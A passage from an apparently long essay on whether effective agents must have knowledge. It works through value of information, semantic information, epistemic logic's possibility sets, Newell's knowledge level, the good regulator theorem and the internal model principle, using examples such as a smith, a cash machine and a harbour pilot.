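John Wentworth, also commenting on Flint's post, described a model from economics in which the goal is explicit. The agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world, but it must choose the same action in any two states that it cannot tell apart. This differs from the usual picture, in which an agent gets some information and then chooses an action.

His example is a medieval smith whose iron may have either of two compositions, each needing a different treatment. If the smith can't tell them apart, he has to treat them alike. Suppose that the two kinds are equally common, and that the right treatment is worth 10 to him and the wrong one 2. Whichever treatment he settles on, he averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Now somebody gives him a piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind of iron. He can match the treatment to the symbol and get 10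 every time, so the paper is worth 4. In general, for actions a, states of the world s and payoffs U,

value of information = E[max over a of U(a, s)] − max over a of E[U(a, s)]

where E is the average over states. The first term is what the agent gets by choosing after it has learned the state, and the second is what it gets from the best single action.

Less reliable information can also have value. If the symbol is right three times in four, the smith averages 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and the paper is worth 2. It carries about 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for the perfect paper, so he gets half of the value from less than a fifth of the information. But information can also be worth nothing. Suppose that 95 pieces of iron in 100 are of the first kind. A symbol that is right three times in four still carries about 0.04 bits, but even when it indicates the second kind, the iron is more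 likely to be of the first, so the smith does best to ignore it.

This measure handles the sunken map fairly well, because it treats value as an expectation. If the map would be useful only in port, and the ship had one chance in ten of sinking on the way home, the map was worth nine-tenths of its full value when the crew drew it, and it would have been worth nothing only if the ship had been certain to sink.

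This measure does not give a single amount of knowledge, though. A smudged copy of a paper can never be worth more than the original, whatever the smith wants. But if one paper describes the iron and another describes the ore still in the ground, a smith would pay more for the first and a mine owner would pay more for the second. And if the smith treats both kinds of iron alike, that doesn't show he can't tell them apart. The difference may not matter for what he is making.

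Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, also argues that knowledge depends on what one is trying to do. On his account, you know something only if you can properly take it as given in every inquiry that you are or should be conducting. In some inquiries, you can't properly take as given things that people usually know, so what you know depends on your interests. For example, a navigator might rely on last year's depth for the harbour entrance when bringing in a dinghy, but she would need to measure it again for a heavily laden ship. On a view like Weatherson's, she could stop knowing the depth because the ship was loaded. The smith's case is different, because changing his product changes how useful the paper is to him without changing the information he gets from it.

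### Semantic information

The smith's paper is worth 4 only because somebody chose payoffs of 10 and 2. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) objected that such measures make information meaningful to the scientist who supplied the goal, not to the system itself. They wanted a measure that would apply to any physical system, so they replaced the chosen goal with survival. They call statistical correlation of the kind that mutual information measures *syntactic information*, and define *semantic information* as the part of it that is "causally necessary for the system to maintain its own existence".

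To find the value of a system's information about its environment, you first choose a boundary between the two, a length of time, and a probability distribution over their starting states. You let them interact, then measure how well the system has lasted. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this the system's *viability* and define it as the negative of the entropy of the system's final state. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms form a living bacterium, so if the entropy is high, the bacterium is probably dead. You then scramble the correlations between the starting states by pairing each system with an environment drawn at random, and repeat the interaction under the same physical laws. The value of the information is the resulting loss of viability.

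If you take birds that have hidden their food for the winter and put them in random forests, they can't find their stores, and more of them will die within the year. Swapping rocks between fields, by contrast, has almost no effect on how many turn to dust within a year, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air will be much the same an hour later. The birds' memories therefore help them survive, while whatever information the rocks and hurricanes have does very little to help them persist.

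The value does not measure how much of the information was useful. A creature might have one bit about where its food is and a thousand bits that make no difference to its survival. So Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambling, in which the system loses some distinctions and keeps others. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of syntactic information that leaves viability unchanged. In their worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row, all equally likely, and an agent in the middle knows which. That is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the semantic information is about 1.37 bits.

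The value can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard this as a form of misrepresentation.

This framework can account for the expert driver. Besides the *stored* information that a system starts with, Kolchinsky and Wolpert define *observed* information, which the system takes in as it acts. We measure it by scrambling the input from the environment while leaving the starting state alone. The expert has nothing stored about the new turn, but she would crash if we scrambled what she sees. The kart that bumps into walls also has observed information, if we judge it by whether it finishes the course, because it would probably get stuck if its bumps registered at random. So this kart has no knowledge by the relocation test but has some information that matters by the scrambling test. These results are compatible because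 the first test measures what the kart has built up and the second measures what it is using now.

General regularities remain a problem, because if something is the same in every environment in the distribution, its entropy is zero and no system can have any information about it. This affects the hurricane's score, since the example moves it only between places with warm water and cool air. If the distribution had included deserts, scrambling would have put some hurricanes over dry land, where they would soon die out, and the value would probably have been high. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the starting distribution is generally the scientist's choice, and suggest that a more objective method would be to use whichever one gives the highest value, but it isn't obvious that hurricanes would still score low under that method.

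Survival is also a strange measure of success for some goal-directed systems. A torpedo's sonar guides it to its own destruction. Scrambling the sonar would make the torpedo last longer, so by this measure the sonar's information has negative value, like that of the bacterium that avoids food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that almost any goal requires a system to keep existing, but concede that the scientist chooses the measure of viability. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), for example, defines semantic information as what a system needs to achieve its goal or to survive, and measures viability as the capacity of a communication channel.

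Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, drops viability. He compares the distribution of possible futures with and without scrambling some information, then divides the difference by the number of bits scrambled. One example is the Buddha's teachings, which changed history without any clear effect on how long the Buddha or his descendants survived. But because the measure includes no goal, it counts every kind of influence. The position of a loose boulder above a harbour town could greatly change the town's future, and the measure would count that influence whether or not the position is knowledge.

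### How much a forager needs

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the survival measure to a simulated animal looking for food. The animal burns fuel at a constant rate, moves at a constant speed, and turns towards any food that its sensor detects. They added noise to the sensor's reading of direction and recorded how long the animal lived in 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels.

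Lifetimes hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, and then they fell steeply. The forager detects food up to a distance R away and collects any that comes within a distance r, so a small error in direction still brings it close enough to eat. At the threshold, it gets log₂(π / arcsin(r/R)) bits from each detection. For example, if R is twice r, this is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and a more accurate sensor would hardly lengthen the forager's life. The threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel.

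Even below the noise threshold, imperfect aim makes the path to the food slightly longer, so lifetimes fall very slightly. If semantic information is defined exactly, as the information the forager needs to avoid any loss of lifetime, the forager needs perfect aim, which takes infinitely many bits. The figure of 2.6 bits therefore depends on a choice about how small a loss to ignore.

Sowinski and colleagues also calculated how long a forager survives when its sensor gives no information about direction. If it could live for time t on its starting fuel, its expected lifetime is t / (1 − v/v*), where v is its speed and v* is the speed at which it would run into enough food by chance to live more or less indefinitely. At half of v* it can expect to live for 2t, and at nine-tenths of v* for 10t. Because v* is lower where more food grows, the same forager will starve in a poor field and thrive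 in a rich one.

### Success without information

These measures all have degrees, and all but Bartlett's depend on a goal or a task. They can also all be zero for a system that succeeds, which favours the graded view. The forager in the rich field stays alive with no information about where the food is, and the kart that bumps into walls gets round the course without accumulating any knowledge of it.

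A defender of the universal view can reply that neither of them is doing anything difficult. Wentworth's model makes this reply precise. A smith who cannot tell the two kinds of iron apart averages 6 at most, so any smith who does better in the long run must have some information about his iron. More generally, whatever does better than the best single action must be responding to differences in the world. The universal view needed a test of effectiveness that doesn't mention knowledge, and this is one. But the kart that bumps into walls also passes the test, since it responds to each wall as it hits it. Anyone who thinks knowledge has to accumulate will say the test shows only that effective systems use information.

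The best single action may also be very good. Suppose the smith discovers a third treatment that is worth 9 for either kind of iron. He can now use it every time and average 9 without knowing which kind he has. Information would raise his average only to 10, so its value has fallen from 4 to 1. For him, a method that works in all cases substitutes for knowing which case he is in, as the graded view would predict.

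Defenders of the universal view can also reply that the smith does know something, namely that the third treatment suits both kinds of iron. If he had inherited the method from his grandfather and never wondered why it worked, that knowledge might exist only in the method itself. None of these measures would detect it if only the kind of iron varied, because the fact that the treatment suits both kinds would stay the same.

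## Knowledge as what an internal state rules out

Under a definition from logic and computer science, the smith does know that his inherited method suits both kinds of iron. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, state it for a system with an environment and several components, each in some internal state. A component knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation where the component has its current internal state.

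The situations compatible with a component's present internal state form its *possibility set*, and the component knows whatever is true in all of them. The smudged slip that could read as 5 or 6 has a possibility set of two lockers, so it knows that the sextant is not in locker 1. It doesn't know that the sextant is in locker 5, even if it is there. The more situations an internal state rules out, the more the component knows.

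In symbols, let R be the set of possible *runs*, or complete histories of the system, and let r_i(t) be the internal state of component i at time t in run r. Then

K_i φ holds at (r, t) if and only if φ holds at every (r′, t′) with r′ in R and r′_i(t′) = r_i(t)

where K_i φ means that i knows φ.

The knower needs no language, reasoning or awareness. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) gives the example of a bedside lamp whose switch, when off, knows that the lamp is not lit. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external, because it is a tool for the designer and the component cannot use it to answer questions. It is close to Dretske's requirement that a signal give a fact a probability of 1, but it does not also require, as Dretske does, that the information cause a belief.

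What a component knows depends on how the others behave as well as on its own state. In another of Moses's examples, four computers in a row each start with a number, and the first must print the largest of the four and nothing else. The first computer has 75 and receives 100 from the second. If each computer, starting from the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the first now knows that the answer is 100. If the second only reports its own number, the first doesn't know the answer, since the third might have 150. Even a computer that has received all four numbers doesn't know the answer if there might be a fifth computer. A computer can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose each message takes one tick of a clock and the computers forward a number only if it is larger than any they have sent before. If no further message has arrived after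 three ticks, the first computer knows that nothing larger is on its way.

### Machines with no stored sentences

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, complained that the theory of the time took a very limited view of knowledge, in which a machine knew a fact only if it stored a sentence expressing it or could derive one from other stored sentences. He proposed looking instead at how the machine's states relate to those of its environment over time, and called this the *situated-automata* approach. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, applied it to digital circuits, starting from single gates and delays.

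The practical attraction is that a designer can do the reasoning in advance and build a machine that does none. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, describe a compiler for this purpose. The designer writes sentences about the environment and about the conditions that the machine should track. The compiler proves theorems from them and uses the results to lay out a circuit, which then updates its stored value at every tick in a fixed amount of time. In simplified notation, the rule for the update is

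new value = Rep(Next(Poss(u) ∩ Poss(v)))

where u is the input and v the old value. Poss gives the possibility set of each, and the intersection keeps the situations compatible with both. Next works out what must be true one tick later, and Rep chooses the stored value that best represents the result. If the actual situation lies inside both possibility sets now, the next one will lie inside the new set, so a circuit that starts out accurate stays accurate.

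In one of their examples, a circuit tracks the age of a man called Fred. The stored value has a validity bit and a number, so (1, 14) means that Fred is at least 14, while (0, 14) gives no information about his age. When the circuit combines two valid values, it keeps the larger. If the designer has included the fact that 18-year-olds can vote, the compiler can add a comparison with 18, and the rest of the machine can act on its output. The finished machine contains no sentence about voting. The designer's knowledge of the voting age has become a comparator, much as the grandfather's knowledge of iron became a habit of the smith's. Infinitely many sentences follow from the machine's state (Fred is at least 13, Fred is at least 12, and so on), but it doesn't have to store them separately.

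It is less clear how much machines of this kind can do. Kaelbling, in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, grants that stored symbols are sometimes the better choice. Vera and Simon, in *Situated Action*, argued that the usual examples of a related movement were thoroughly symbolic, and doubted that any systems that weren't could be extended to complex tasks. Neither point counts against the definition of knowledge, which applies just as well to a machine that stores sentences.

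### The Knowledge of Preconditions Principle

Suppose Alice asks a cash machine for 50, her balance is either 30 or 80, and the machine's line to the bank is either working or dead. If the line works, the machine enters the state "enough" or "not enough", depending on her balance. If the line is dead, it enters the state "no answer" whatever her balance. The possibility set for "enough" contains one situation, in which she has 80. The set for "no answer" contains two, one in which she has 30 and one in which she has 80.

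The bank requires the machine never to pay out more than the customer has. If the machine paid in the state "no answer", it would pay in both situations compatible with that state and break the rule in one of them. It must therefore refuse Alice in that state even when she has 80, as the machine in Moses's version does. The bank's rule mentions only her balance, but a machine can't obey it unless it knows, when it pays, that her balance is sufficient.

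Moses's *Knowledge of Preconditions Principle* generalises this. If component i's internal state completely determines whether it performs an action α, and a condition ψ holds whenever i performs α, then i knows ψ whenever it performs α.

To prove it, suppose that i performs α at some point without knowing ψ. By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible point at which i has the same internal state and ψ is false. Since the internal state determines whether i performs α, i also performs α at that point, where ψ is false. This contradicts the second assumption.

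This theorem is the strongest support for the universal view. It doesn't depend on how the system works, what it is made of, or whether its designer ever thought about knowledge. Moses applies it to a jellyfish that never stings its own flesh and so must be able to tell friend from foe. It also applies to the go-kart that corrects its course only after hitting a wall. The kart showed no knowledge in the relocation test because it had accumulated none. But by Moses's theorem, it knows at each correction that there is a wall, provided nothing else could register as a bump.

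The theorem has a very short proof and in a sense restates the definition. It is useful because it converts a requirement about the world, which an engineer cannot build directly, into a requirement about internal states, which an engineer can. Moses reports that he and two colleagues applied it twice to the problem of getting fault-prone computers to agree on 0 or 1. The first application gave them, roughly, the rule that a computer should choose 0 once it knows that some computer started with 0. The second added the rule that it should choose 1 once it knows that no computer knows of a 0. Any protocol that decides faster than the resulting one in some cases must decide more slowly in at least one other.

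The principle extends to actions that several components must coordinate. If Bob must act before Alice does, and some condition must hold when Bob acts, then Alice has to know that Bob knew the condition held, as long as each remembers having acted and the condition, once true, stays true.

### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that the internal state determines the action. Moses calls such actions "conscious", a term that can include a jellyfish's sting. He notes that the theorem as stated doesn't cover systems in which a component isn't guaranteed a turn to act at each step, but that variants exist for those systems and for components whose programs leave some choices open.

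The assumption also fails when something outside the component controls whether the action happens. Suppose a cash machine tries to pay everyone, but its drawer opens only when the bank's central computer releases a lock, which it does only for customers with sufficient funds. The machine knows nothing about anybody's funds. A defender of the universal view can redraw the boundary to include the lock and the central computer, and this larger system does know. But if the boundary includes the whole world, the internal state leaves only one situation possible, so the system knows everything and the theorem is trivial.

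The second assumption is that the condition holds without exception. If the machine pays wrongly once in a million times, then sufficient funds are not a necessary condition of its paying, and the theorem doesn't apply. A nearly perfect machine nearly knows on average, but not necessarily in every state. If 99 payments in 100 are proper, then the probability that funds suffice, averaged over the states in which the machine pays, is 0.99. But the machine might pay in just two states, one that accounts for all 99 proper payments and another in which it always pays wrongly. Paying in the second state then guarantees that the customer's funds are insufficient. Rosenschein, working with Michal Irani, extended situated automata to probabilities and met a related difficulty, which is that a condition that is very probable given the state of one component may be very improbable given the states of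 others as well.

Exactness matters even more when systems must act together. Moses proves that if several components can perform certain actions only simultaneously, each must have *common knowledge* of any condition for those actions, meaning that they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on without end. Yet Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* shows that, formally speaking, practical systems cannot attain common knowledge. If so, no practical system can guarantee exactly simultaneous responses to a new signal. The paper also defines weaker kinds of common knowledge, which systems can attain in many cases of interest. The amount of knowledge a system needs to succeed therefore depends on how exact the success has to be, which suits the graded view better than the universal one.

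Finally, the theorem implies knowledge of something in particular only if the system has an action that is right in some possible situations and wrong in others. The smith's third treatment suits the iron in every possible situation, so he knows that it suits the iron, but by this definition his anvil knows it too.

### Knowing too much

The anvil's problem arises for any object modeled as having only one internal state. Its possibility set contains every possible situation, so it counts as knowing whatever is true in all of them. The obvious fix is to count only facts that are false in some possible situation. The anvil then knows nothing and the cash machine still knows about Alice's balance, but the smith no longer knows that his method suits both kinds of iron.

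The smith can get this knowledge back if we consider more histories. Suppose his grandfather tried many treatments and kept the one that worked. If the third treatment had ruined one kind of iron, the grandfather would have dropped it, and the smith would now have a different habit. If the possible runs include those histories, the smith's habit rules them out, whereas the anvil's state does not. The same reasoning would let a moth know what natural selection has built into it. If the grandfather chose the treatment at random and was lucky, his grandson's habit rules out nothing, so the smith doesn't know.

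A second objection is that this definition makes knowledge closed under logical consequence. If φ is true throughout the possibility set and φ implies χ, then χ is too. A system therefore knows everything that follows from what it knows, and it knows every theorem of mathematics, since theorems are true in every situation. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. By this standard, duck_master knew the product of 384,384 and 20,201 before using a calculator.

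Seel (1991) argued in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems* that the problem comes from imagining that agents work by manipulating formulas, so that each inference in the logic stands for a step in the agent's thinking. Some fast-reacting systems don't manipulate formulas. We can say that the Fred machine knows that Fred is at least 12 without supposing that it has worked this out.

The reply works well for circuits but less well for navigators. Suppose a navigator can work out from her chart and tide tables when her ship can cross a sandbar, but the calculation takes an hour. If we count the chart and tables as part of her internal state, she knows the crossing time as soon as they are aboard, and the hour's work adds nothing to her knowledge. Mutual information had the same defect in the astronomer's case. Moses accepts that the definition ignores the difficulty of computing what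 one knows. He separates the engineer's job of getting knowledge to the agent from the job of making sure the agent detects that it has it. A cash machine that receives the bank's answer in a cipher it can't read has the knowledge but can't detect it. Knowledge in this sense is therefore necessary for reliable action but far from sufficient.

### Which situations are possible?

Everything so far has depended on R, the set of possible runs, which somebody has to choose. A lamp switch that is on knows that the lamp is shining if no run in R includes a burnt-out bulb or a faulty cord, but not if even one does. Likewise, a thermostat that reads "too cold" knows that the room is cold only if R excludes runs with jammed sensors. Regulation theory has a similar device, the belief map, with which an observer assigns to each internal state the environment states that the system is taken to consider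 possible.

The choice can even determine which kinds of knowledge are possible. Fagin and colleagues describe a case where Alice doesn't know whether p is true, but does know that Bob knows p if it is true and doesn't know that p is false if it is false. This state is impossible if p is a fact about the weather, both have already made their observations, neither ever forgets, and they can exchange honest messages. If p were false, Bob could tell Alice that he doesn't know p, and she would deduce that p is false, even though neither of them had any evidence of it beforehand. Alice can follow this argument herself and conclude that p is true, which contradicts her ignorance. Now suppose instead that p is "the line between us is working", and that Alice sends Bob a greeting over it. If the line works, Bob gets the greeting and knows that it works. If the line is dead, he hears nothing and can't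 tell whether it is dead or Alice sent nothing. Alice has had no reply, so she is in the state that was impossible in the weather case.

If we admitted every run that the laws of physics allow, hardly any device would know anything about its surroundings, because those laws allow bulbs to burn out and sensors to jam. At the other extreme, if we admitted only the actual history of the world, any component that never returned to an earlier internal state would know everything true at the time.

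A better reply for the universal view is that the theorem uses the same set of runs, R, for success and for knowledge. If an analyst adds a run in which a faulty line reports "enough" for an empty account, the machine no longer knows, but it also loses its perfect record, because it now pays when it shouldn't. There is no choice of R on which the machine always gets it right and doesn't know. The analyst's assumptions therefore determine both how much a system knows and how reliable it is.

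They can do this without any change inside the machine. Suppose the bank's answer is a minute old, and Alice's husband may have withdrawn 50 from their joint account since. The state "enough" is then compatible with a balance of 30, so a machine that pays in that state doesn't know that funds suffice. The bank can fix this by setting the 50 aside before it answers. The machine then knows that funds suffice, even though its program and internal state are the same as before.

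### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, a computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence research, defined knowledge through behaviour instead. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) starts from the fact that engineers describe one computer at several levels, with voltages at the circuit level, bits at the logic level and symbols at the program level. Newell proposed another level above the program, at which the system is an agent with goals, knowledge and a body that can act. The agent follows the *principle of rationality*: if it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer must attribute to the agent for this principle to yield its behaviour.

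An observer who attributes knowledge to a system must also attribute goals to it, and different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. If the cash machine refuses Alice, perhaps its goal is to pay everyone who has the funds and it doesn't know her balance. Or perhaps it knows her balance and its goal is to save its last notes for somebody else. Newell thought that goals were stable enough for observers to infer them from behaviour. Here, an observer could test the two explanations by reconnecting the line and seeing whether the machine pays Alice.

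On this account, no structure inside the agent is its knowledge in the way that particular memory cells hold a list of symbols. Newell argues for this with a chess position. The player may need to consider whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on without any limit that an observer could set in advance. The board and the player's memory are finite, but the list of facts that might affect a move is not. A data structure can supply these facts only together with processes that work them out as they become relevant, which Newell summarized by saying that a representation is knowledge plus access.

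The separation also helps with prediction. Someone who knows what a chess player wants and can see the board can often predict the next move without knowing anything about the player's brain. When programmers say a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that its present processes could never reach the right move from its present data. But the argument from chess is less persuasive for simple devices. Newell conceded in a footnote that agents with finite knowledge are possible, if extraordinarily limited, and the cash machine with three states seems to be one. Its relevant knowledge would fit on a short list, and an engineer could point to the register that holds the bank's answer.

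Knowledge in Newell's sense can be false, which is perhaps the largest difference from knowledge defined by possibility sets. He followed his field in treating all knowledge as liable to error and leaving questions of certainty to philosophers. If a crew's chart omits a reef, Newell's observer says the crew knows the channel is clear, and correctly predicts that they will steer into the channel. Most philosophers would call this belief. The observer can explain mistakes that possibility sets cannot represent, but Newell's definition does not distinguish a navigator who knows the coast from one who is confidently wrong about it.

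A description at the knowledge level also leaves out the time and effort that thinking takes. Newell accepted that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, and defended this as an approximation. It works for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures, but not for predicting what a person can prove after a few minutes with a new set of axioms, which requires a description at the program level. Sometimes even complete knowledge doesn't determine what an agent will do. Newell's example is a story by Frank Stockton in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors. She knows that one hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival who will marry him, and she signals which to open. She wants him to live but doesn't want to lose him, and nothing she knows determines which door she will choose. Newell also didn't try to explain how knowledge comes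 to be *about* doors or tigers. He assumed that it is, and left the explanation to the program level and the levels below it.

He did insist that the knowledge level is real, whereas he read the philosopher Daniel Dennett's similar "intentional stance" as existing only in the eye of the observer. His reason was that levels don't apply to everything. Just as not every electrical circuit contains logic gates, not every physical system behaves as the principle of rationality predicts. This requirement excludes the anvil and the rock in orbit, which count as having knowledge under the definition based on possibility sets.

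But it also makes the universal view true almost by definition. Newell held that systems have knowledge if we can attribute rationality to them, and that it is unclear in what sense any others could. If an effective goal-directed system is one that reliably chooses actions that lead to its goals, an observer can use the principle of rationality to predict its choices, but must attribute some knowledge to it to do so. How well this description fits remains an open question. Newell thought that real systems only approximate it and are rational precisely to the extent that they do.

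## Whether every effective controller has a model

On Newell's account, no structure inside a system has to correspond to its knowledge. Ten years earlier, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970) had claimed to prove that anything that regulates a system as well and as simply as possible has to be a model of it, which sounds like the opposite. They said that designers had until then treated model-making as optional, and that their theorem made it compulsory. They also said it showed that a successful brain has to learn by forming models of its surroundings. If they were right, anyone who counts having a model as having knowledge would have a mathematical argument for something close to the universal view.

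### What the 1970 proof shows

In the theorem, a system's state and a regulator's response together determine an outcome. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a pheasant's flight and a hunter's aim determine whether the shot hits. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

Suppose a ship is heading north through a narrow channel where the current flows east, flows west or is slack, each a third of the time. The helmsman responds correctly to a westward or slack current. When the current flows east, he tosses a coin and steers either west, which keeps the ship in the channel, or east, which runs it aground. The ship stays in the channel five times in six, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If he always steers west in an eastward current, the ship never runs aground and the entropy is zero.

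The proof generalises this. If a regulator sometimes gets one outcome and sometimes another from the same state of the system, it could instead always get whichever of the two is more common overall. That would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and so lower the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each state of the system. It might still choose at random between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator always makes the same response to the same state.

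Conant and Ashby count a regulator as a model of the system if its response is a function of the system's state. They admit that some optimal regulators contain needless randomness and so are not models even in this sense.

But a function can have the same value everywhere. The smith whose third treatment suits both kinds of iron treats every piece the same way. If the treatment always gives the same result, he is an optimal regulator and hence a model of his iron. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says it is not sensible to call such a regulator a model. It also mentions a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit. Both that thermostat and a helmsman who runs aground every time are optimal, because low entropy requires only that the outcome be predictable.

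The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the exact state of the system. The theorem therefore describes how a regulator would use perfect information about the system, but does not show that a regulator needs any knowledge of it.

### Remembering before the task is known

John Wentworth tried to repair the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), where he wrote that the original might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. He first gave the regulator data related to the system's state, instead of the state itself, and had it maximise an expected payoff. The data then affect the best response only through the probabilities they give to the possible states. If two sets of data give the same probabilities, the regulator faces the same problem, and responding differently would add needless complexity. *A Generalization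 of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that are partly random.

A regulator of this kind behaves as if it worked out the probabilities and acted on them. It doesn't have to contain any probabilities, since a table listing the right response to every reading would produce the same behavior. To show that something inside the regulator must be a model, Wentworth had it receive its data before learning its task, and limited what it could remember in between.

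For example, suppose a harbour pilot takes soundings over a sandbar in the evening, writes a note, and discards the soundings. In the morning she learns which ship is waiting and decides whether to bring it in. The soundings give a probability of 0.6 that the bar is clear on one evening and 0.9 on another. If every ship gained 1 by crossing safely and lost 1 by running aground, she should bring the ship in on both mornings, and a note reading "probably clear" would be enough. But a ship with a fragile cargo might gain 1 by crossing and lose 4 by running aground. It should cross at 0.9, where its expected gain is 0.5, and wait at 0.6, where it would lose 1 on average by crossing. If such a ship might arrive, the pilot needs to write different notes on the two evenings.

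Now suppose the ships vary so much that for any two different sets of probabilities, the best decision differs for at least one ship. The pilot must then write a different note for each set of probabilities. If she also keeps her notes as short as possible, she will write the same note whenever two evenings' soundings give the same probabilities, because the best decision would be the same on both evenings for every ship. Each note therefore corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities. Whatever code she uses, her notes record everything the soundings revealed about the bar and nothing else about the soundings.

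This is a much better reason to call something a model. It also adds to the smith's case, where how much he would pay for the information in a paper depended on what he wanted to make. A system whose future goals are still unknown has to keep any information that might turn out to matter.

The conclusion depends on all of Wentworth's conditions: the decisions are optimal, the data arrive before the task, the tasks vary enough, and the system stores as little as possible. If the pilot didn't have to minimize storage, he or she could keep every sounding and calculate the probabilities only when a ship needed them, or use a table and never calculate them. A thermostat has only one task and acts on the reading it has just taken, so the repaired theorem doesn't apply to it.

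### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result that does apply to devices with one task. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states it informally by saying that a good controller incorporates a model of whatever generates the signals it has to follow. He compares this to an old river pilot's advice to the young Mark Twain to "steer by the shape that's in your head".

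Suppose a room loses 3 degrees an hour on a cold day, and its heater supplies 1.5 degrees an hour for each degree the room is below the setting. The room will settle 2 degrees below the setting, because at that temperature the heater replaces the heat the room loses. Now add a component whose output rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm. This output stops changing only when the room is at the setting, and by then the component must be supplying all 3 degrees an hour on its own. Engineers call the component an *integrator* because it adds up past errors. Its output now equals the heat loss, although nothing in the heater measures heat loss.

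An integrator can match any constant loss because it holds its output constant when its input is zero. If the loss rose and fell every day, the integrator's output would always lag behind. To cancel such a loss exactly, the controller would need a component that can rise and fall with the same period. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes integral control as historically the clearest success of regulation theory.

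Wonham's general version covers any system with a finite number of states and makes three main assumptions:

- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches states in which regulation is perfect and stays in them.
- While regulation is perfect, the controller receives no error signal, so its next state depends only on its present state.
- Someone who saw only the sequence of controller states, and knew how everything worked, could work out the state of the outside world.

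Let w be a state of the outside world once regulation is perfect, α(w) the world's next state, and γ(w) the controller state that accompanies w. Since the controller's next state depends only on its present one, there is a rule β that takes each controller state to the next, and

γ(α(w)) = β(γ(w))

In other words, the controller running by itself stays in step with the world. It also has a different state for each state of the world. If two states of the world shared a controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence after both, and nobody could use that sequence to tell the two states apart, which contradicts the third assumption.

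In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag calls the internal model principle a "mold" for many theorems, each with its own technical conditions. He notes that some extra condition is needed, because a device whose output is always zero regulates perfectly without a model of its input. Wonham's stronger version requires regulation to remain perfect when the system's parameters change. Sontag instead requires the output to react briefly to sudden changes in the input before it returns to normal.

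Sontag had in mind biological systems such as the bacterium *E. coli*, which reacts when the concentration of a chemical around it changes, then returns to its usual level of activity if the new concentration persists. In the model of this process that he discusses, the total concentration of receptors, bound and unbound, acts as the integrator. This total changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the activity and its usual level, so it is steady only when the difference is zero.

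The principle is consistent with Conant and Ashby's view that regulation by error can never be perfect. They pointed out that the centre in a cow's brain that responds to cooling blood can act only after the blood has begun to cool. Wonham's regulation allows this kind of initial error because it is perfect only in the long run.

But these assumptions are strong. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many controllers violate the requirement to run without outside signals while regulation is successful. For example, a heater that must keep a draughty room between 19 and 21 degrees has to keep responding even while the temperature is in that range. They also find it hard to justify the standard version's assumption that each state of the environment eventually corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Without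 this assumption, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself, but not that it models the environment alone.

The requirement that the controller's states reveal the world's state is easier to meet. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests treating two states of the world as one if the controller never behaves differently in them. But the conclusion then covers only differences that the controller already responds to. For example, a controller with only one state models a world with only one state.

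### Machines that seem to have no model

Roboticists, meanwhile, had examples that suggested otherwise. Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without explicit representations (recounted in Richens, Abel and colleagues, *General agents contain world models*, 2025). A robot built this way doesn't need a map of the chairs, because it can check for a chair each time it is about to move.

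Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles are simpler still. In one design, a cart has two light sensors at the front, each wired to the motor of the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the cart swings left towards the lamp. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) cites Braitenberg's work among the apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby. These machines contradict the title of the 1970 paper more than its theorem, since the cart's response is a function of the light that reaches it.

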